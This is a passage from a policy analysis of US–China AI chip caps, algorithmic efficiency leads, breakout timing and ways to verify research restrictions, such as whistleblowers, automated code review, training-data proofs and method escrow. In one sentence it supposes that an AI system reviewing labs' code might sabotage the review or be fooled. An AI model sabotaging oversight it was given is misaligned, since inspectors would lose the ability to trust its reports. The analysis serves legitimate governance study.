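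If both states' own research is equally fast, any initial lead eventually falls to 1×, which is no lead. With s at 0.25, a 3× lead would fall to 2.3× after one year and 1.3× after five. A permanent lead therefore requires the leader to keep making discoveries faster than the follower. If the leader is faster now mainly because it has more chips for experiments, an equal cap would remove that cause, but it would not remove an advantage that comes from the leader's researchers or AI systems.

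Automated research could widen the lead even if it sped up both states' research equally. If it doubled both speeds, the yearly gains of 3× and 2× would become 9× and 4×. Unless copying also became faster, the eventual lead would rise from 1.5× to 2.25× with s at 1, and from about 5× to about 26× with s at 0.25.

The observed lag between countries gives only a rough estimate of s. If efficiency triples each year, a steady seven-month lead in methods is a 1.9× lead in efficiency. That implies an s of about 0.63 if the follower's own research alone would double its efficiency each year, but about 1 if it would raise efficiency only 1.6×. An agreement that made research more secret could reduce s. Halving s from 0.63 would eventually raise the lead from 1.9× to 3.6× and cut the follower's margin from 92 days to 20.

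The model doesn't cover the case where a follower makes an important discovery first. CSIS expects China to look for algorithms that need much less compute, since these would make American chip controls less effective. If China found one and kept it secret, equal caps would preserve a Chinese lead.

### Three designs for a cap

An agreement could leave research unrestricted, freeze it, or leave it unrestricted while lowering the cap over time. The next table compares these designs after two years, starting from the worked example with a 3× lead. Yearly gains remain 3× and 2× and s remains 0.25, except under the freeze, where both research and copying stop. Preparation still takes 60 days and detection takes 120.

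| Design | Chips per state | Lead | Leader's training time | Follower's training time | Follower's margin | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research free | 100,000 | 3.8× | 11 days | 40 days | none | none |
| Research frozen | 100,000 | 3× | 96 days | 289 days | 36 days | 229 days |
| Research free, cap falls by two-thirds a year | 11,100 | 3.8× | 96 days | 364 days | 36 days | 304 days |

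If research is unrestricted, the lead grows only slightly, but both states become so efficient that either could finish a breakout before detection. Faster copying would make the agreement fairer but not safer. With the copying parameter s at 1, the lead would fall to 1.5× within a year, but by then the follower could also break out undetected. With s at 0.25, after one year the leader would still have 50 days to react to a breakout by the follower.

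Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would keep s high by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. It would therefore need other safeguards against a breakout.

A **research freeze** preserves whatever lead exists when it starts. In Gan's version, the capability gap stays the same because both countries stop adopting better methods as well as looking for them. The follower could still close the gap faster after a breakout if its compute had grown during the freeze. In Gan's main example, two years of such growth cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 5.7. A chip cap that held compute constant would prevent this speedup.

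Both the leader and the follower would care when the freeze starts. The leader would want to finish its next discovery first, and the follower would want more time to copy the leader's last one. Both would have reason to hurry their research before the freeze. A less strict freeze could ban new research but let developers learn methods that others already use. If s is 0.25, a 3× lead would then fall to 1.9× after two years.

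Making the states more equal also has a downside for the leader, because it can prevent an agreement. Under Gan's assumed monitoring costs, an agreement can begin only if the follower would take at least 6.9 months to catch up after a breakout. A follower with equal compute would take only 4.4 months, so the agreement could not begin. Halving the monitoring costs would lower the requirement to about 3.5 months and make the agreement possible again.

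Lowering the cap by two-thirds each year cancels a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. The leader's training time stays at 96 days, so the follower's margin stays at 36 days even though the lead has grown. The follower would still be second, and its own training run would take longer than before, but it would be no more exposed to a breakout by the leader than on the first day.

The schedule depends on a correct guess about how fast efficiency will improve. If the leader's efficiency rose tenfold a year, then after two years of the same cuts it would need only nine days to train the forbidden system. Cancelling that yearly gain would require cutting the cap to 1,000 chips by then. Hidden chips would also matter more as the cap fell. The undetected site with 7,900 chips in the earlier example would add 8% to a state's permitted hardware at the start and 71% after two years of the scheduled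 cuts.

People would not necessarily lose access to the AI they already use, because the compute needed to run equally capable models seems to be falling slightly faster than this cap would. But the states would give up most of the growth in AI services that an unchanged cap would allow.

### How the cap would look from each side

Some people in both countries believe that slowing down would favour the other country. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and therefore gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. NIPP also rejects counting and capping AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on an entire industrial base.

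Chinese critics see proposals to slow AI as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts see both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as efforts to contain China. An article on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, warns that a joint slowdown based on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification could turn American industry standards into international rules that limit China's room to catch up.

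These critics were responding mainly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a coordinated slowdown that would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A slowdown on those terms would preserve the American advantage in chips as well as methods, so China's hostility to it is weak evidence about an equal cap.

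Some Chinese objections would apply to an equal cap too. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". An adviser who opposes restrictions on AI development in general is unlikely to welcome a cap just because it is equal.

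Under an equal cap, Washington would know how many chips it had given up, but it would have to guess how good China's unpublished methods were. CSIS thinks the United States might discover a major Chinese advance only one or two years after it happened. If methods improved threefold each year, that much hidden progress would amount to a 3× to 9× gain, enough to cancel or reverse a 3× American lead. Beijing would have the same problem with American models that companies use internally before releasing them.

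Even a twofold hidden advantage would shorten the reaction times in the worked example. If China's true efficiency were twice what Washington believed, Washington would have 85 days to react to a Chinese breakout instead of 229. If the American lead were 6× rather than the 3× Beijing could see, Beijing would have no time to react to an American one, instead of 36 days. Each government knows its own secret methods and has to allow for the other's, so each could reasonably conclude that the same cap put it at a disadvantage.

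## What an agreement could measure, restrict or share

Inspectors cannot count an efficiency lead, but an agreement could try to limit it by restricting research and checking training data. It could also set caps low enough to account for a large lead, or require states to share their methods. It could set unequal caps, but the two governments would first have to agree on how large the lead is.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

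Restricting research would slow the growth of a lead, but developers would keep the methods they already know. Scher does not settle which research to ban, but lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, in four groups.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches | A small project leaves few traces |
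| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans | Forbidden work can move elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what AI systems write | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| Spread of AI systems and knowledge | 3 | Securing secret methods, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading | Methods and models are easy to copy |

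Five of the 28 make violations less likely or harder but don't reveal them. One example is public orders from national leaders against secret AI projects.

Many of the mechanisms would work better on companies than on governments. Organisations might have to register research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations. They might also have to submit statements from five or more employees that no forbidden research was under way. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Resident auditors would see more, and there is a precedent for them in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

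The restrictions also carry political risks. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to repress people or suppress legitimate research, and that secrets could leak through it.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. Someone inside a project can explain its purpose, which a satellite image of a building cannot show. Scher suggests anonymous channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The model for the rewards is a US programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

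A whistleblowing scheme is cheap and intrudes little on honest researchers. A determined state could weaken it by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and keeping the team small. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 148, the size of DeepSeek's V3 team, would have a 77% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of 20 would have an 18% chance. Whistleblowing therefore becomes less useful as AI systems replace human researchers and teams shrink.

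Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and recruit sources close to known researchers. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

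A suspicion could lead to interviews or a short-notice search. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever done so, so an AI agreement might need routine inspections that no government has to request.

Governments may also keep inspectors out for ordinary reasons of military secrecy. Barnett points out that a state might refuse access to classified AI programmes, and that its rivals could not then rule out a violation even if no such programme existed. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

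### Reviewing code and training runs

Scher considers automated methods the best way to monitor declared organisations. An AI system would read their code, experiment records and research documents, and report only signs of forbidden work. It could review far more material than human auditors, and the organisations would not have to show their trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

Inspectors would have to confirm that the reviewing system received all the relevant code every time. They would also need confidence that it was competent, hard to fool and not sabotaging the review. Even then, a state could move forbidden work to computers that the system did not monitor.

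Checking monitored training runs for new methods would address part of this problem. A state might develop a method on a small secret cluster, but it would need many more chips to train a powerful model with it, and its largest clusters would be monitored. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement described earlier, suggests a whitelist under which monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement and inspectors would flag anything newer.

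The whitelist would not constrain a state that openly broke the agreement and expelled the inspectors. It would still make the breakout riskier, because the state could not have tested its secret methods beforehand in large monitored runs.

### Why secret data centres are the hardest problem

Scher concludes that the hardest challenge is the risk of data centres that inspectors do not know about, which a state could use to test ideas and run AI systems that do research. About half the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI concedes that even compliance with the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters probably cannot be reliably verified.

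A covert project is easier to hide if AI systems can do the research. Scher therefore includes measures to prevent developers from building such systems, including limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Models in late 2026 already do a substantial share of AI research, so these measures may be too late.

Another option is to monitor what AI systems write and block forbidden research. But users might disguise the work, and a capable model can run on few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every cluster. They also could not rely on a state's promise to delete the model. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's parameters an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips.

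### Proving what data a model learned from

If an agreement restricted improvements in training data, inspectors would need to know what data a developer had used. Scher and Thiergart describe a direct check in which the developer sends its code, data and settings to a data centre that both states trust. The data centre repeats parts of the training run and compares the results with saved copies of the model. This could verify almost every property of the run, but the developer would have to hand over its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a supporting technology, in which chips record snapshots of the model during training, was one to five years away.

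A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct while keeping its inputs secret, would avoid the disclosure. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it computationally impractical to prove a whole training run for a large language model. Their system instead proves how well a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations they tested took 131 seconds. Such a proof would help an inspector verify a test score, but it does not identify the training data.

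Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, offer a cheaper way to certify the data itself:

1. At every training step, the developer's software records compact fingerprints of the model and of the data it is learning from.
2. The software links the records in a signed chain, so that nobody can alter one later without breaking the chain.
3. It repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data and training rule produce the recorded change in the model.

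The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many steps the software repeats and how many were falsified. If the software repeats 1% of the steps and detects every false step it repeats, it has a 63% chance of catching a developer who falsified 100 steps and a 95% chance of catching one who falsified 300. A developer who needed to falsify only a few steps would probably not be caught.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. Training the largest took up to 1.19 times as long with the method. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. This assumption may be reasonable for academic research, the main purpose of the system, but a national intelligence agency might be able to tamper with the program.

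Other methods look for statistical signs that a model has recently seen particular data. Liu and Sharma warn that these methods can miss data the developer did not declare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that training-data proofs have had only limited experimental tests. The proofs also rely on a random order of data, which does not suit a model that keeps learning from new experience.

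Specialised chips could eventually certify what types of data a model was trained on. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that they would provide no information about data centres that use other chips. They also would not reveal data that a state was stockpiling for a breakout. Even with a perfect record of the data, inspectors would still have to decide whether it was forbidden. Scher suggests simpler rules, such as limits on AI-generated text or on the subjects the data covers.

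### Measuring a secret method

Negotiators might be able to measure a method's efficiency without seeing how it works. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the two states would build and guard together. Each state's secret code could be run there in small experiments on known data to estimate how performance improves with compute. If both states submitted their methods, the results would give a direct estimate of one state's efficiency lead over the other.

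Each state would choose what to submit, so it could hold back its best method. The small experiments might also understate a method's advantage if that advantage grows with scale. States would worry about leaks, because even a test for one known technique would reveal whether a rival uses it. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate over each test but do not know where that process would end.

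They also suggest an escrow. When the agreement begins, each state would deposit a cryptographic commitment to its code, a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them. Each state would have to publish the code after a few years, or sooner if it wanted to train a very large model. The leader would keep its advantage for a limited time, and the follower could confirm that the published code matched the deposit. But the escrow would not reveal a method that the leader never deposited.

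### Setting a cap for a lead of unknown size

An agreement could instead assume a large lead and set the cap accordingly. This requires an estimate of how much compute the forbidden system needs, but no access to secret methods.

Suppose a government wants 180 days to respond after it detects a breakout. As in the earlier worked example, detection takes 120 days, preparation takes 60, and the forbidden system needs 10^27 FLOP at the follower's efficiency. The whole breakout must then last at least 300 days, of which training takes 240. The breakout formula gives the largest number of chips a state could safely have:

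maximum chips = C / (A × operations per second per chip × training time)

For a 10× lead, this is 10^27 / (10 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.07 × 10^7), or about 12,000 chips. The table's last column allows for the hidden site of 7,900 chips from the earlier example.

| Largest plausible lead | Maximum chips | Cap if 7,900 more are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 121,000 | 113,000 |
| 3× | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 10× | 12,000 | 4,200 |

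A government that knew only that the lead was between 2× and 10× would have to plan for 10× and insist on a cap of 4,200 chips. If the forbidden system needed only 10^26 FLOP, the maximum would be 1,200 chips. The hidden site already has more than that, so no cap could provide the 180 days.

The cap would also have to fall as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, the maximum would drop from 12,000 chips to 7,900 in less than five months, at which point the state could have no permitted chips. If research restrictions slowed progress to 10–32% of its previous speed (the range calculated earlier from Scher's guess about research effort), the cap would instead reach zero after between 14 months and almost four years. To last, a low cap therefore needs both effective research restrictions and a good search for hidden chips.

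Training thresholds would have to fall too. With a threefold yearly efficiency gain, the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP limit would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years to keep the strongest permitted models at the same level. With a tenfold gain, it would have to drop to 10^22, the draft's current monitoring line.

### The cost of very low limits

Very low limits would forbid a lot of harmless work. Under the assumptions used earlier for AI researchers, 4,200 chips could run about 4,500 copies of a large model at once, which is far too few for a country where millions of people use AI.

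The draft agreement limits training runs rather than the number of monitored chips, so it would leave people more access to AI than a chip limit would. But its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is strict. MIRI says a run of that size costs about a million dollars, which many companies can afford. It also believes the much larger frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and acknowledges that too low a threshold would waste a huge amount of value.

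MIRI defends the low threshold by citing uncertainty about what scale is dangerous and the progress in methods it expected during the year or two before an agreement could take effect. To reduce the burden, the draft would let people keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. Negotiators could adjust the thresholds, and uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests would be exempt. Exemptions would create work for inspectors, though, because a state might try to disguise general training as a medical project.

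Another way to keep more chips in service would be to make them hard to use in a breakout. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. If a rival or a group of states controlled the licences, a government that left the agreement might lose the use of much of its hardware. But participating governments would have to trust whoever controlled the licences not to switch off their chips during an unrelated dispute. Reliable licensing systems do not yet exist, and Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access to hardware can undermine any control built into it. A state could therefore prepare to remove the controls before breaking out.

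### Sharing methods

If the leader published its methods, the follower would no longer need to catch up through its own research. In the earlier example with 100,000 chips and a 3× lead, this would cut the follower's breakout time from 349 days to 156, and the leader's margin after detection from 229 days to 36. The follower's margin would stay at 36 days, because the leader could still break out as quickly as before. Sharing alone would therefore equalize the two margins without making either state safer.

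The agreement could restore the lost time by also cutting the cap to a third of its level, or about 33,000 chips. Both states would then need 349 days to break out, leaving each a margin of 229 days. This might appeal to both, since the follower would gain more than six months of safety and the leader would lose none. This arrangement depends on the leader sharing everything. If the leader held back a method that doubled its efficiency, the follower's margin would be only 85 days.

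Harack and colleagues distinguish between confirming that shared knowledge is authentic and confirming that nothing is missing. A receiving state can often do the first, for example by repeating an experiment, but the second would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Even if the leader routed all its declared research through facilities that automatically share the results, it could still do other work elsewhere.

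Public release would also help everyone outside the agreement, including people with small unmonitored clusters. Harack and colleagues consider sharing advanced algorithms only with selected experts or representatives of key states. That would slow the algorithms' spread, but a method can leak through a single person or file. Harack and colleagues also note that publication would make it harder for a state to build a model much stronger than inspectors expect, as long as public methods are nearly as good as secret ones.

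Joint research would give both countries' scientists the same experience, including practical knowledge that papers leave out. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources highly verifiable even today, because the members can observe the institution they share. Each state could still use the joint project's discoveries in a separate secret programme. Like publication, successful joint research would shorten every member's breakout time unless it were limited to safety or narrow applications.

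Governments could share knowledge of dangers while keeping their training methods secret. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an alert system for serious AI incidents that American and Chinese officials proposed in September 2026. Such a system would be a modest start. The United States once shared technology with the Soviet Union for controlling nuclear weapons. But when it considered helping Pakistan in the same way, Pakistani officials feared that the technology might let Washington disable their weapons. A follower could likewise distrust software from the leader, even if it was meant for safety.

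### What inspectors could verify, and when

Harack and colleagues judged how verifiable different agreements were in 2025 and how verifiable they could become.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a joint goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
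| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The third row matters most for chip caps and monitored training. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computation with confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that protects data during use, or with new monitoring devices on network cables. Both approaches need the neutral data centre and continuous physical monitoring of the hardware. They would show only what known chips had done, so states would still rely largely on intelligence gathering to find unknown ones.

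Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, are more cautious about timing. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. They want the two countries to develop the tools in a way both can trust, since neither is likely to accept inspection equipment that only its rival understands.

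Barnett argues that waiting does harm that governments cannot later undo. Among the developments that could prevent them from restraining AI, Barnett rates a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can later accept inspections, and it might recover scattered chips at great expense, but it cannot make researchers everywhere forget a better training method.

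In the example with a 10× lead, a year's delay at a threefold yearly gain would cut the maximum cap from 12,000 chips to about 4,000. Negotiators could still choose a lower cap, but only until hidden chips alone were enough for a breakout. Barnett says nobody knows how to recognise such a point in advance, and therefore recommends acting early.

The same argument supports cutting caps before sharing methods. The states can raise a cap that turns out to be lower than necessary, but they cannot take back a published method.
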